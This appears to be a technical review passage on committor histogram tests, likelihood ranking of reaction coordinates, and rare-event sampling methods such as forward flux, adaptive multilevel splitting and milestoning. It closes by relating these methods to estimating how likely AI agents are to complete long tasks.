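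A variable with no bearing on the outcome can pass a test that checks only the average committor. In *The influence of solvent on surface adsorption and desorption*, Farahvash, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) simulated a carbon monoxide molecule leaving a platinum surface under water. The molecule's orientation had no clear relation to whether it left, yet at a tilt of 125° the average committor was about 1/2, with individual values spread very widely.

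A reaction coordinate can be poor even if the average committor rises steadily along it. In the nickel-aluminum alloy that Liang and colleagues studied, the average committor rose smoothly with the growing crystal's size, yet size was a poor coordinate. Adding a second variable, how well ordered the crystal was, did not solve the problem. The committors of 214 small, well-ordered crystals still covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

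The researchers then divided these crystals by how regularly their nickel and aluminum atoms alternated. The 55 most regular had committors close to 1, and the 54 least regular had committors close to 0. Liang and colleagues concluded that the three variables together capture the mechanism. Their result is strong evidence that the third variable matters, but weaker evidence that no fourth variable does, because committors so close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary. Crystals of intermediate regularity, with a predicted committor near 1/2, would have been a harder test.

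### Correcting for noise

Part of a histogram's width comes from the measurement itself. Twenty runs from a state with a committor of exactly 1/2 will often split 12 to 8 or 9 to 11, so even a perfect coordinate produces some spread. In 2006 Baron Peters published a correction for this:

σ_H² = σ²(1 − 1/*N*) + μ(1 − μ)/*N*.

Here σ_H is the standard deviation of the histogram, σ is the standard deviation of the true committors, μ is their mean, and *N* is the number of runs from each state. The last term is the noise that would remain if all the states had the same committor. To find the true spread, the chemist solves for σ:

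σ² = [*N*/(*N* − 1)] × [σ_H² − μ(1 − μ)/*N*].

The table shows the spread to expect in the histogram for four sets of states, all with an average committor of 1/2.

| True committors | True spread (σ) | Histogram spread, 20 runs per state | Histogram spread, 100 runs per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exactly 1/2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Clustered around 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
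| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With 20 runs per state, a chemist can easily tell a perfect coordinate (histogram spread 0.11) from one that mixes two opposite populations (0.41). The second row has a true spread of 0.15, which Farahvash and colleagues cite as the gold standard for a good coordinate. With the same number of runs, that coordinate's histogram would be about 60% wider than a perfect one's.

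The noise depends on the number of runs from each state, so the correction is still needed with a large number of states, although Farahvash and colleagues write that it becomes unnecessary. Adding states makes the histogram smoother but doesn't reduce the noise. Because the formula removes the average effect of the noise, a chemist who wants only the true spread does better, for a fixed total number of runs, with many states and few runs from each. If the true committors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 100 states with 20 runs each give σ to within about 5%, while 20 states with 100 runs each give it to within about 11%.

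### What published tests found

A small error in a coordinate can make it fail the test. In *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting*, Church, Blumer and colleagues (2024) simulated a single particle moving in two dimensions between two wells, which lay 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometers) to either side of a barrier. They held the particle at the top of the barrier, collected 1,000 states and started 100 runs from each. With the position along the line between the wells, *x*, as the coordinate, the histogram had a single peak at 1/2. When they rotated this coordinate by 3° and repeated the test, the histogram had two peaks, near 0 and 1.

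Such a small rotation matters because the landscape is about ten times as long in the other direction, *y*. At 57 Å from the center along *y*, a 3° tilt moves the supposed transition line by 3 Å, from the barrier to the bottom of a well. Many states where the rotated coordinate had its transition value were therefore already in A or B.

The test can also compare complete models of the committor. In *Computing committors in collective variables via Mahalanobis diffusion maps*, Evans, Cameron and Tiwary (2022) used two methods to calculate the committor from the same simulation data for seven particles that rearrange from a trapezoid into a hexagon. The older method assumes that random motion is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, while theirs allows it to vary. The two methods put the transition on opposite sides of a region where the particles tend to get stuck in intermediate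 shapes.

To decide between the two models, the researchers took 1,000 points where each model predicted a committor of 1/2 and started 200 runs from each point. The histogram of committors estimated from these runs peaked at 0.5 for the new method and 0.75 for the older one. On an easier problem, a change of shape in alanine dipeptide, typical errors were only 0.014 for the new method and 0.036 for the older one, so that test alone would not have revealed how badly the older method could fail.

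Some reaction coordinates improve but still narrowly miss the standard. For carbon monoxide on platinum, neither the molecule's distance from the surface nor the amount of water around it was good enough alone. Farahvash and colleagues combined the two and reduced the true spread to 0.18, slightly above the standard of 0.15. They acknowledge that the combined coordinate may still omit some subtler property of the water.

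*The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (Minh and Sarupria, 2026) tests a coordinate for salt crystals forming in water at three concentrations. The coordinate is the size of the largest crystal multiplied by a measure of how well ordered it is. At each concentration, the researchers chose 100 states with an estimated committor between 0.45 and 0.55 and started 20 runs from each. The histograms of the committors measured from these runs peaked near 1/2 at all three concentrations, so they accepted the coordinate.

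An earlier study, *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism* (Minh, Hall and colleagues, 2025), passes a coordinate on this kind of test if its histogram peaks at about 1/2. This rule is lenient, because a histogram can peak there and still have many states far from 1/2 on both sides. Peters's corrected spread would show how many states the coordinate misjudges.

### Ranking candidates by likelihood

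A full histogram test for every candidate would take far too many simulations. In 2006 Peters and Bernhardt Trout published a way to compare candidates that needs only one outcome from each starting state. Transition path sampling already produces these outcomes, since every trial path starts from a known state and ends in A or B.

For each candidate coordinate *q*, the chemist assumes that the committor rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, *p*(*q*). A computer then adjusts the curve's position and steepness to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The score is the logarithm of that probability:

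ln *L* = (sum of ln *p*(*q*) over runs that ended in B) + (sum of ln[1 − *p*(*q*)] over runs that ended in A).

A run that ended in B adds −0.11 to the score if the curve gave B a 90% chance, −0.69 if it gave 50%, and −2.3 if it gave 10%. The best candidate has the score closest to zero.

Leitold and colleagues used a version of this method that also accounts for how fast the system is moving along the coordinate. In the reaction they studied, one chlorine approaches a carbon atom as another leaves. The traditional coordinate is the difference between the two carbon-chlorine distances. They added measures of how the surrounding water shifts the electric charges in the reacting molecules and of how far the carbon has passed through the plane of its three hydrogen atoms.

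| Coordinate | Score (ln *L*) |
|---|---|
| Water's effect on the charges only | −2,743 |
| Bond distances only | −1,258 |
| Bond distances and carbon's position | −1,237 |
| Bond distances and water's effect | −1,178 |
| All three | −1,160 |

An extra variable can never make the best fit worse, so chemists require a minimum improvement before they accept one. Leitold and colleagues set this minimum at half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 4.2 points here. Both additions easily exceeded it. The water variable alone predicts little better than a coin toss, which would score about −2,840, but adding it to the bond distances improves the fit more than the other addition does.

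The histogram test gave a different ranking. Adding the water variable narrowed the histogram, but the combination of all three variables, which had the best likelihood score, did poorly. Leitold and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different states the two methods used. The likelihood score came from path-sampling states, most of them close to the barrier, where the carbon's position helps predict the outcome. Far from the barrier, the carbon can pass through the plane of the hydrogens by chance when the outcome is already settled. The histogram test included states like these, which widened the histogram.

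A likelihood ranking also can't find a variable that nobody put on the list. Minh and colleagues simulated crystals forming from two kinds of particle, one with standard forces between particles and one with softer forces. For both, they chose crystal size multiplied by crystal order as the reaction coordinate, and both histograms peaked near 1/2. They later added another variable to the list, the fraction of the crystal made up of partly ordered particles at its surface. For the standard particles, a new combination using this fraction then ranked first and also passed the histogram test, so the first coordinate had passed even though a better one existed.

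### Learning the committor with neural networks

Likelihood ranking assumes a simple curve and a short list of variables. A neural network can estimate the committor from many measurements of a state and learn a much more complicated relationship between them. Ma and Li describe two ways to train one. Jung and colleagues, who built AIMMD, maximize the same kind of likelihood as Peters and Trout. Mori and colleagues first measure committors for a set of states and then minimize the cross-entropy, which reflects how far the network's predictions are from the measured values.

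The choice of training states affects what the network learns. Jung and colleagues' states lie mostly near the transition, while Mori and colleagues spread theirs evenly over committors from 0 to 1. According to Ma and Li, Mori and colleagues' network identified the angle θ₁ as important in alanine dipeptide, which other machine-learning methods developed since Ma and Dinner's original 2005 program had missed.

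People had to decide how to describe the water for the network that Okada and colleagues trained on separating ions. Kang, Zhang and colleagues do not use such hand-made descriptions in *Committors without descriptors* (2026).

Chemists can also train a network without measured committors, because the committor satisfies an equation. A state's committor equals the average committor of the states the system moves to next, with values fixed at 0 in A and 1 in B. Training can penalize the network for deviating from this equation. Evans and colleagues consider neural networks one of the two most promising ways to solve the equation from simulation data. The other is diffusion maps, which they used because the results are easier to interpret.

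Researchers still have to check a learned committor. Some, including Frassek and colleagues, measure the correlation between predicted and estimated values instead of using a histogram test. This is a weaker check, because crystal size in the nickel-aluminum alloy also correlated well with the average committor. Evans and colleagues used a stronger check for their two models: they collected states for which the network predicted a committor of 1/2 and started new runs from them.

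Noise also limits how precisely individual predictions can be compared with measurements. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) gives a formula for the average error of a measured committor. The error is smallest for states near A or B. For a state with a committor of 1/2 and 100 runs, it is 0.04, so even a perfect model's prediction would differ from the measurement by that much on average.

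*Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) calculates an overall error as the difference between two numbers, neither of which requires knowing the true committor. For a small peptide, a check against actual outcomes gave a typical error of 0.062 in the transition region. A method like this could save many simulations, but one of the two numbers may be an estimate, and a poor estimate can make the calculated error too small.

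### What a passed test leaves open

Computing time limits how thoroughly chemists can test a reaction coordinate. Church and colleagues used 100,000 runs per coordinate on a system of only one particle, and Evans and colleagues used 200,000 per model on a system of only seven. Minh and Sarupria used 2,000 runs at each concentration. Ma and Li note that the number of coordinates a chemist can feasibly test falls sharply as the system gets larger.

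Most tests also check the coordinate at only one value. Ma and Li say that passing the test is necessary and sufficient for a true reaction coordinate, but the model used by Church and colleagues shows why a pass at the transition value isn't sufficient. Its landscape is symmetric about *x* = 0, so every state there has a committor of exactly 1/2, whatever its value of *y*, and *x* was certain to pass.

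Away from the top of the barrier, *y* should matter, because the barrier is low in a narrow gap around *y* = 0 and four times as high elsewhere. A particle 1 Å past the top has a fair chance of crossing back if it is in the gap, but almost none if it is far from the gap. A histogram test at *x* = 1 Å would be a much better check of whether *x* alone is enough as a reaction coordinate.

The tested states may also leave out part of the transition. When Minh and colleagues simulated the standard particles, they found a group of poorly ordered crystals that earlier studies had not reported. They started runs from 100 of these crystals, and the distribution of committors peaked near 1/2, so the crystals belonged to the transition state. They suspect that one earlier study missed these crystals because it began with a well-ordered one, which steered the later paths towards similar crystals.

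The committor also depends on where the chemist draws the boundaries of A and B. On flat ground, a random walker five steps from A and five from B has a committor of 1/2. If B's boundary moves five steps further away, the committor falls to 1/3. The exact boundaries matter much less when a high barrier separates A and B, because a system well past the top rarely comes back.

Carbon monoxide leaving platinum is closer to the flat case, since nothing holds the molecule in place once it has left. Farahvash and colleagues counted the molecule as having left once it was 5 Å away. They also added an artificial well far from the surface to make runs finish sooner, and judged it too far from the transition state to affect the result.

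A coordinate that works under one set of conditions may fail under another. Farahvash and colleagues found that the molecule's orientation didn't matter at 300 kelvin (27 °C), but cautioned that it might at higher temperatures. Liang and colleagues expect the alternation of nickel and aluminum to matter less in a much colder melt, because the crystal grows before the atoms have time to arrange themselves.

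Minh and Sarupria tested for this kind of change directly in the salt study. They collected 3,992 complete transitions across the three concentrations, and the same coordinate ranked first and passed at each one. But the crystals formed differently. At the lowest concentration, the ions usually became ordered as they gathered, while at higher concentrations they more often formed a large disordered clump first and crystallized inside it.

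## What a poor coordinate does to an estimated rate

Chemists often have to work with a coordinate that would fail the histogram test. They usually want the rate of a reaction, which is the number of jumps from A to B per unit of time spent in A. If the rate is *k*, the average wait for a jump is 1/*k*. The effect of a poor coordinate depends on how the method uses it. Some methods use the coordinate to calculate the rate, so a poor one gives the wrong rate even with unlimited computing time. Others use it only to allocate computing effort, so a poor one leaves the average result correct but can make most individual results far too low.

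### Counting crossings

Transition state theory, the classical way to calculate a rate, uses the coordinate to draw a dividing surface between A and B, usually at the top of the free-energy barrier. The rate is

rate = ½ × *s* × *P*(*q*₀),

where *s* is the average speed along the coordinate at the surface and *P*(*q*₀) is the probability density of finding the system there, relative to A. The ½ is there because only half the systems at the surface are moving towards B.

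According to *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths*, transition state theory gives the exact average frequency of crossings for any surface that divides state A from state B. But a system may cross back and forth before it settles in B, or it may fall back to A for good. The formula counts every forward crossing as a jump from A to B, so the calculated rate is too high when either happens.

Chemists correct for this with a transmission coefficient, κ, which is the true rate divided by the calculated one. For the sodium and chloride ions, which stayed together for about 20 picoseconds instead of the predicted 3, κ was roughly 0.15.

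To measure κ, a chemist starts many runs at the surface with random velocities and averages the starting velocities of the runs that end in B. If the surface is good, most of the runs that end in B start out moving towards it. If the surface is poor, something else has already determined the outcome, so the runs that end in B start out in both directions almost equally often and their velocities nearly cancel.

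Measuring the small remainder takes a lot of computing. If all runs start at the same speed and half of them end in B, about 100 runs are enough to measure a κ of 1 with a standard error of 10%. Measuring a κ of 0.01 with the same percentage error takes about two million. The correction works for any surface in principle, but *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) describes such methods as rather sensitive to a poor coordinate for this reason.

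### Hidden slow variables

The formula also needs the free energy at the top of the barrier, where the system almost never goes in an ordinary simulation. Umbrella sampling divides the coordinate's range into windows and runs a separate simulation in each, with an added force that keeps the system inside the window. The chemist then corrects for the force and joins the results into one graph. Metadynamics instead adds a little energy at every value of the coordinate the system visits, which gradually fills the valley until the system crosses the barrier.

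Both methods speed up motion only along the coordinate. All other variables have to reach their usual distributions without help, and a hidden slow variable may not do so in the time available.

Suppose a molecule moves along *x* from A to B, and a hidden variable *y* can be 0 or 1. The molecule starts with *y* = 0 and can switch to 1 only while it is near A. The free energy halfway along *x* is 15 *k*T above the bottom of A if *y* = 0 and 10 *k*T above it if *y* = 1. The barrier to switching *y* is 12 *k*T, measured from the same point. Each extra *k*T makes a crossing about 2.7 times rarer. The easiest way to reach B is to switch *y* first, so the barrier that limits the rate is 12 *k*T.

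If the simulations are too short for *y* to switch, it stays at 0 in every window. The chemist measures a barrier of 15 and calculates a rate about 20 times too low. Metadynamics produces the same error, because the energy it adds depends only on *x* and does not help *y* switch.

With much longer simulations, *y* takes both values as often as it should, and the graph correctly shows a barrier of 10. But transition state theory then gives a rate about seven times too high, because *x* is still the wrong coordinate and a graph along it doesn't show the switch.

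*Let's Stalk about Membranes* bases the sampling on the committor instead. The committor has the smallest average squared slope of all functions equal to 0 in A and 1 in B, so a computer can search for it without any measured committor values. This rule assumes that friction dominates the atoms' motion.

### Using the coordinate only to place the stages

Multilevel splitting estimates a rare probability in stages, restarting copies of the runs that got furthest. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes Kahn and Harris's 1951 description of the method. When a simulated particle enters a more important region, it splits in two, and each half carries half the original weight.

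Forward flux sampling applies this idea to reaction rates. The chemist places a series of surfaces between A and B, at increasing values of the coordinate. An ordinary simulation in A shows how often the system crosses the first surface, and the program saves the system's exact state at each crossing. *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019) suggests placing the first surface where only 0.1% to 1% of the states in A lie beyond it.

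The program starts new runs from the saved states and stops each one when it reaches the second surface or falls back to A. It saves the states that reached the second surface, starts more runs from those, and continues like this to B. The rate is

rate = (first crossings per unit of time) × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ,

where each *P* is the share of runs from one surface that reach the next. If the system crosses the first surface once per nanosecond and 10% of runs succeed at each of four stages, it jumps to B once every 10 microseconds on average.

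The probabilities multiply as they do in the milestone method for agents. Each new run starts from the exact state an earlier run reached, so the calculation doesn't require the system's behavior after one surface to be independent of how it got there.

The choice of coordinate changes where paths split, but not the average estimate. If a path with a weight of 1 splits into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 1/10, so the total weight that reaches B is, on average, the same as without the split.

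The number of copies affects how much computation the method needs. Glasserman and colleagues showed that a path with probability *p* of reaching the next level should split into about 1/*p* copies, so that on average one gets there. With more copies, the number of paths grows very rapidly, and with fewer, the method loses its advantage over ordinary simulation.

In *Adaptive particle techniques and rare event estimation*, Cérou and Guyader proposed a version called adaptive multilevel splitting for systems that researchers don't understand well enough to set the levels in advance. The method might start with 100 copies of the system and run each until it returns to A. It then discards the copy that made the least progress and replaces it with a duplicate of a more successful one, which continues with new random numbers from the furthest level the discarded copy reached. Each replacement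 multiplies the estimated probability by 99/100, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 2,060 replacements. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats this and subset simulation, the engineers' technique, as the same method.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proved that the estimated probability is unbiased for any coordinate and any number of copies. Earlier proofs, such as that in *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015), covered only an idealized version of the algorithm.

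The proof requires the program to replace every copy tied for last place. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that replaced only one of the tied copies. It estimated a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², while the true value was about 86 times higher, at 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They had deliberately chosen a large time step, which makes ties more common.

Forward flux sampling has a similar weakness, because it requires every path to pass the surfaces in order. *Forward-Flux Sampling with Jumpy Order Parameters* (2017) agrees that a poor coordinate normally reduces the method's efficiency and not its accuracy, but does not extend that claim to coordinates that can change a lot in a single step. Almost all the coordinates chemists use for crystallization can change this way. For instance, the size of the largest crystal increases suddenly when two crystals join.

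### Right on average and usually too low

An unbiased method can still give the wrong answer most of the time. Suppose 1% of the states at the first stage always lead to success and 99% never do, and the coordinate doesn't distinguish them. The true chance of success from this stage is 1%. A chemist saves 50 of these states at random and starts runs from them.

| Good states among the 50 | Share of repeats | Estimated chance of success |
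|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 6% or more |

As with end-to-end success counts for agents, the estimates average exactly 1%, yet most repeats report zero and none can report 1%.

Starting more runs from the same 50 states doesn't help. With a good coordinate, every state at this stage would have the same 1% chance of success, and 100 runs from each of 50 states would produce about 50 successes, with a relative standard error of 14%. With the poor coordinate, the same 5,000 runs would produce no successes in 60% of repeats. The chemist needs more states, about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one good state.

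A chemist whose simulation takes a lot of computing time may repeat it only a few times. When a distribution is this skewed, the few high results are needed to keep the average right, so discarding them as outliers or reporting the median biases an otherwise unbiased method.

Glasserman and colleagues found a severe case with two queues in series, where every job passes through the first and then the second. They estimated the chance that the second queue would reach a certain length before the system emptied. They used the length of the second queue as the coordinate, an obvious choice because the event was defined by that length.

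This worked when the second queue was busier. For a target of 100 jobs, the estimate was within 8% of the true probability, which was about 10⁻³⁰. When the first queue was busier, the method still worked for a target of 20 jobs, but for 100 jobs the estimate was too low by a factor of 40. The reported error was ±188%, and the true value was still 14 times the top of that range.

When the first queue is busier than the second, a very long second queue usually results from the first building up and then draining into it. A path passes the early levels if its second queue has grown a little, and on most such paths the first queue is nearly empty. These paths have advanced along the coordinate but have little chance of going much further.

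### Two routes to the same state

Bréhier and colleagues studied a particle that could travel from A on the left to B on the right through an upper or a lower channel. They tried several coordinates, including the particle's distance from A and its horizontal position. The results below come from two million repeats per coordinate, each using 100 copies of the particle.

| Result | Distance from A | Horizontal position |
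|---|---|---|
| Repeats with no success | 19% | 1% |
| Successful repeats using only the upper channel | 45% | 0.08% |
| Average estimate in those repeats | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Successful repeats using only the lower channel | 52% | 98% |
| Average estimate in those repeats | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average over all repeats | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The estimates based on distance from A are much more precise, and they put about 70% of the total probability in the upper channel. With horizontal position as the coordinate, nearly every successful repeat went through only the lower channel and typically gave an estimate about a third of the correct value. The rare repeats that went through only the upper channel gave estimates about 4,000 times higher, which brought the average back up.

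Horizontal position also produced far fewer zeros, so a chemist who chose between the two coordinates by how often each produced a success would have picked the worse one.

In a longer series of six million repeats, the 1,000 highest estimates made up about three quarters of the average when the coordinate was horizontal position, and about an eighth when it was distance from A. A smaller sample would probably miss most of these high values and so underestimate both the probability and the uncertainty. The confidence intervals for different coordinates might then not even overlap. Specialists call this "apparent bias" because the method looks biased although it isn't.

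A second experiment showed that the two routes, not the rarity of the event, caused the large scatter. Bréhier and colleagues used a landscape that they could adjust to have one route or two. All the coordinates they tried gave similar scatter with one route, but horizontal position gave much more than the others when there were two. They conclude that a good coordinate should keep the balance between routes roughly the same from one level to the next, and that a coordinate close to the committor is a good candidate.

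Even the committor doesn't remove the skew completely. When the true probability is one in a billion, the median estimate is about 10% too low with 100 copies and roughly 65% too low with 10, according to a formula in the same paper.

Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several coordinates until their confidence intervals overlap. Intervals that don't overlap are a clear sign that the sample is too small, but overlap is weaker evidence that it is large enough, because all the coordinates might lead the copies away from the same route.

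A chemist can also use the first results to improve the coordinate. Allen and colleagues describe a method by Borrero and Escobedo that estimates committors from a forward flux calculation without running more simulations. If 2 of 10 runs from a state reach the next surface, at states with committors of 0.3 and 0.5, the first state's estimated committor is (0.3 + 0.5)/10, or 0.08. The chemist works back from B in this way to get a value for every saved state, then fits a new coordinate to these values. One round was enough in several test problems, including a simple model of protein folding. But the fit can use only the states the first calculation found, so it may not reveal a route that calculation missed.

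### Milestoning

Milestoning, which Faradjian and Elber introduced in 2004, also places surfaces along the coordinate. Maragliano, Vanden-Eijnden and Roux (2009), in *Free Energy and Kinetics of Conformational Transitions from Voronoi Tessellated Milestoning*, describe the method as reconstructing a system's long-time behavior from how it crosses these surfaces, which they call milestones. The chemist starts short runs on each milestone, stops each run when it reaches a neighboring milestone, and records which one it reached and how long it took.

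For example, suppose there is one milestone between A and B. The system takes 1 nanosecond to get there from A. From the milestone it takes another nanosecond to reach a neighbor, which is B in 10% of runs and A in 90%. If *T*_A and *T*_M are the average times to reach B from A and from the milestone, then

*T*_A = 1 + *T*_M and *T*_M = 1 + 0.9*T*_A,

so *T*_A is 20 nanoseconds. The chemist has calculated this from runs that each last about 1 nanosecond, and can do all of them at the same time.

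Joining the runs like this assumes that once a system reaches a milestone, its earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. The runs start from a standard distribution of states on each milestone, whereas forward flux sampling starts runs from the states that earlier runs reached.

In the two-variable example used earlier to illustrate the committor, milestoning with a milestone at *x* = 5 would use the average committor there, 50%, instead of the 5% that applies to systems coming from A. It would therefore predict that a system needs two attempts on average to reach B, when it actually needs 20. More runs would only measure the 50% more precisely, so a poor coordinate biases milestoning in a way that it does not bias splitting.

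One remedy is to place the milestones far enough apart that where the system came from no longer affects what it does next. In 2008 Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues showed that this spacing is unnecessary if the committor is constant on each milestone. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) explains that the calculated rate is then exact, apart from sampling error, however close together the milestones are.

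Suppose three neighboring milestones have committors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. From any point on the middle one, the chance of reaching the 0.5 milestone before the 0.1 milestone must be 25%, because the average committor of the next milestone must equal 0.2, and 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The point where the system arrived on the middle milestone therefore doesn't affect which milestone it is likely to reach next.

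Lin, Lu and Vanden-Eijnden (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Optimal Milestoning (with a Detour via Exact Milestoning)*, proved rigorously that milestoning gives correct average travel times between milestones when the backward committor, the probability that the system last came from A and not from B, is constant on each milestone. For systems in equilibrium whose motion looks the same forwards and backwards in time, the surfaces where the backward committor is constant are the same as those for the ordinary committor. The proof covers motion dominated by friction, though Lin and colleagues expect most of their results to hold with small changes when momentum matters too.

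A chemist has to know the committor already to place such milestones. Exact milestoning avoids this requirement by also recording where on each milestone the runs arrive and starting the next runs from those points. The choice of milestones is then formally arbitrary, according to *A mathematical framework for exact milestoning* (2015). However, the chemist has to track a whole distribution of arrival points on every milestone, whereas ordinary milestoning needs only the probabilities and times of the moves between milestones.

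## Where the chemistry applies to AI agents and where it does not

An agent attempting a long task and a molecule changing shape both take many partly random steps and rarely reach the outcome of interest. The main concepts correspond as follows.

| | Molecular simulation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state (A) | A stable arrangement of atoms | The instructions, files and tools at the start of the task |
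| Final state (B) | Another stable arrangement | The completed task |
| Trajectory | The atoms' positions and momenta over time | The agent's messages and actions, and their results |
| Progress variable | For example, the distance between two ions | For example, the number of milestones passed |
| Committor | Chance of reaching B before returning to A | Chance of completing the task before failing or running out of budget |
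| Restart from an intermediate state | Copy the atoms' positions and draw new momenta | Restore the files and message history and let the model choose new actions |

A milestone count is analogous to a proposed reaction coordinate. If runs with the same count have very different chances of finishing, it could fail for the same reason as the distance between two ions.

### Links that researchers have published

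Højmark and colleagues say the milestone method is closely related to subset simulation but gets its starting points differently. Subset simulation makes random changes to states that have passed a level and keeps the new states that still pass it. The milestone method starts from one human-written solution or from the agent's own successful runs. Restarting from the agent's own runs is closer to forward flux sampling, which also reuses saved states.

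Weighted ensemble sampling, one of the rare-event methods they recommend, runs many copies of a system, duplicating those that advance and stopping those that don't. They also cite a method designed for systems that are not in equilibrium, which suits agents because their runs never reach equilibrium. These methods still need a progress measure. Ma and Li warn that with a poor one, weighted ensemble simulations can get stuck in irrelevant states and take longer than ordinary simulation.

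Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues group their tests from prepared states with multilevel splitting, because both calculate the probability of a rare event from the chances of passing successive stages. Unlike splitting, their method aims to put an upper limit on the risk of a whole campaign. They also don't count the resources needed to create the prepared states, which splitting gets from its earlier stages.

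Neither paper tests whether runs at the same milestone have the same chance of finishing.

Other researchers have applied rare-event methods to the text that language models write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, with stages of increasingly severe behavior. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting and reports fewer estimates of zero.

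*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies transition path sampling, another method from chemistry, to a small language model trained on children's stories. It studies how often the model writes text that is very hard to read. The researchers' program cuts an existing text at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme readability scores. The researchers then correct for that preference. With about 400 million generated tokens, similar to the number they used for ordinary sampling, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. However, each text was only 100 tokens long, and the model used no tools.

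### Estimating success from sampled continuations

The closest common practice in machine learning comes from training models to solve math problems. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores each step of a solution without paying people to do it. For each step, a model is given the solution up to that point and writes eight continuations, whose final answers are then checked. The "soft" score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The "hard" score is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

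The soft score is calculated in the same way as a committor estimate, and the connection is exact under certain conditions. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from that state onward. *A semigroup method for high dimensional committor functions based on neural network* (2020) points out that the committor is this value if the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) gives the same correspondence, with a reward of 1 for reaching B and 0 for reaching A.

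In practice, the scores often don't meet these conditions. *Math-Shepherd* trained its scoring model on the hard labels because they were more convenient. With eight continuations, a step with a 5% chance of success has about a 34% chance of getting a hard label of 1, and a step with a 50% chance of success gets a 1 almost every time. Hard labels can't distinguish a step that might lead to success from one that is certain to. The continuations also came from a separate model, so the scores measured that model's chance of success, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the solution.

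Researchers soon also used sampled continuations with agents. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) scores an agent's actions by the average final reward of continuations. *ATLaS* (2025) uses similar estimates to find the critical steps in a run, with a discount factor of 0.99. Applied at every step, that discount would reduce the value of a certain success 50 steps away to about 0.61, so a discounted value is not a probability of success. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) restores a game and the agent's context, then tries each possible action several times. It measures the average points gained within a fixed number of decisions, which may be only weakly related to the chance of winning.

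Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, came closer to a committor measurement. They cut models' written reasoning at many points and estimated the chance of a correct answer from each point, usually by sampling 128 continuations. On problems from a math competition, this chance rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct solutions, depending on the model. In others, it fell sharply when the model followed an unhelpful idea, then recovered. In up to 20%, it stayed near zero until very late, usually because the model guessed the answer.

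A milestone count behaves differently because it can only rise. If an agent passes a milestone but damages something it will need later, its count rises even though the agent is now less likely to finish.

### No published histogram test on agents

A limited search of papers published up to December 2026 found no committor tests or histogram tests of AI agent runs. The closest studies cover simpler cases.

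*PS-PPO* (2026) measures success rates at a fixed point in a solution, much as a histogram test fixes the value of a coordinate. A model wrote a full solution to each of 500 math problems. The researchers then kept the first 50% or 75% of each solution and sampled 32 new endings. For both models tested, over 90% of the solutions that were eventually correct already had a success rate of at least 80% at the three-quarter point.

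This shows that most successful solutions were nearly settled by then, but it leaves out the solutions that ended wrongly. A histogram test would include both, because it tests whether the coordinate separates successful solutions from failed ones. During a run, an evaluator also can't use the share of the text completed as a guide, because the final length is unknown until the run ends.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, use the word "committor" and cite the chemical theory. They studied a language model that starts with a blank sequence and gradually fills it in. Developers often add guidance, an adjustment at every step that pushes the text towards the prompt. Zhou and colleagues estimated the chance of meeting the prompt's requirements from the same partial text, with and without further guidance. They also looked for the earliest point where they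 could switch guidance off with little loss.

The point at which guidance stopped mattering varied widely between prompts, even for the same type of requirement. For three types of requirement, choosing the cut-off separately for each prompt gave success rates about 10 to 13 percentage points higher than the best single cut-off. The share of the process completed was therefore a poor predictor of that point. The test used outputs of 64 tokens, which are very different from a task with hundreds of actions.

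*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks how the probability of an agent's next move changes as it reasons. These changes show when the agent has settled on one of four directions, but not whether the move will help it reach the final goal.

### What belongs to an agent's state

A committor has a definite value only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. A simulation contains every atom, but it is less obvious what an agent's state should include. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026), it includes the state of the environment, the history the model can see and the number of steps remaining. The history matters because two agents with identical files may have different chances of success if only one remembers why an earlier approach failed.

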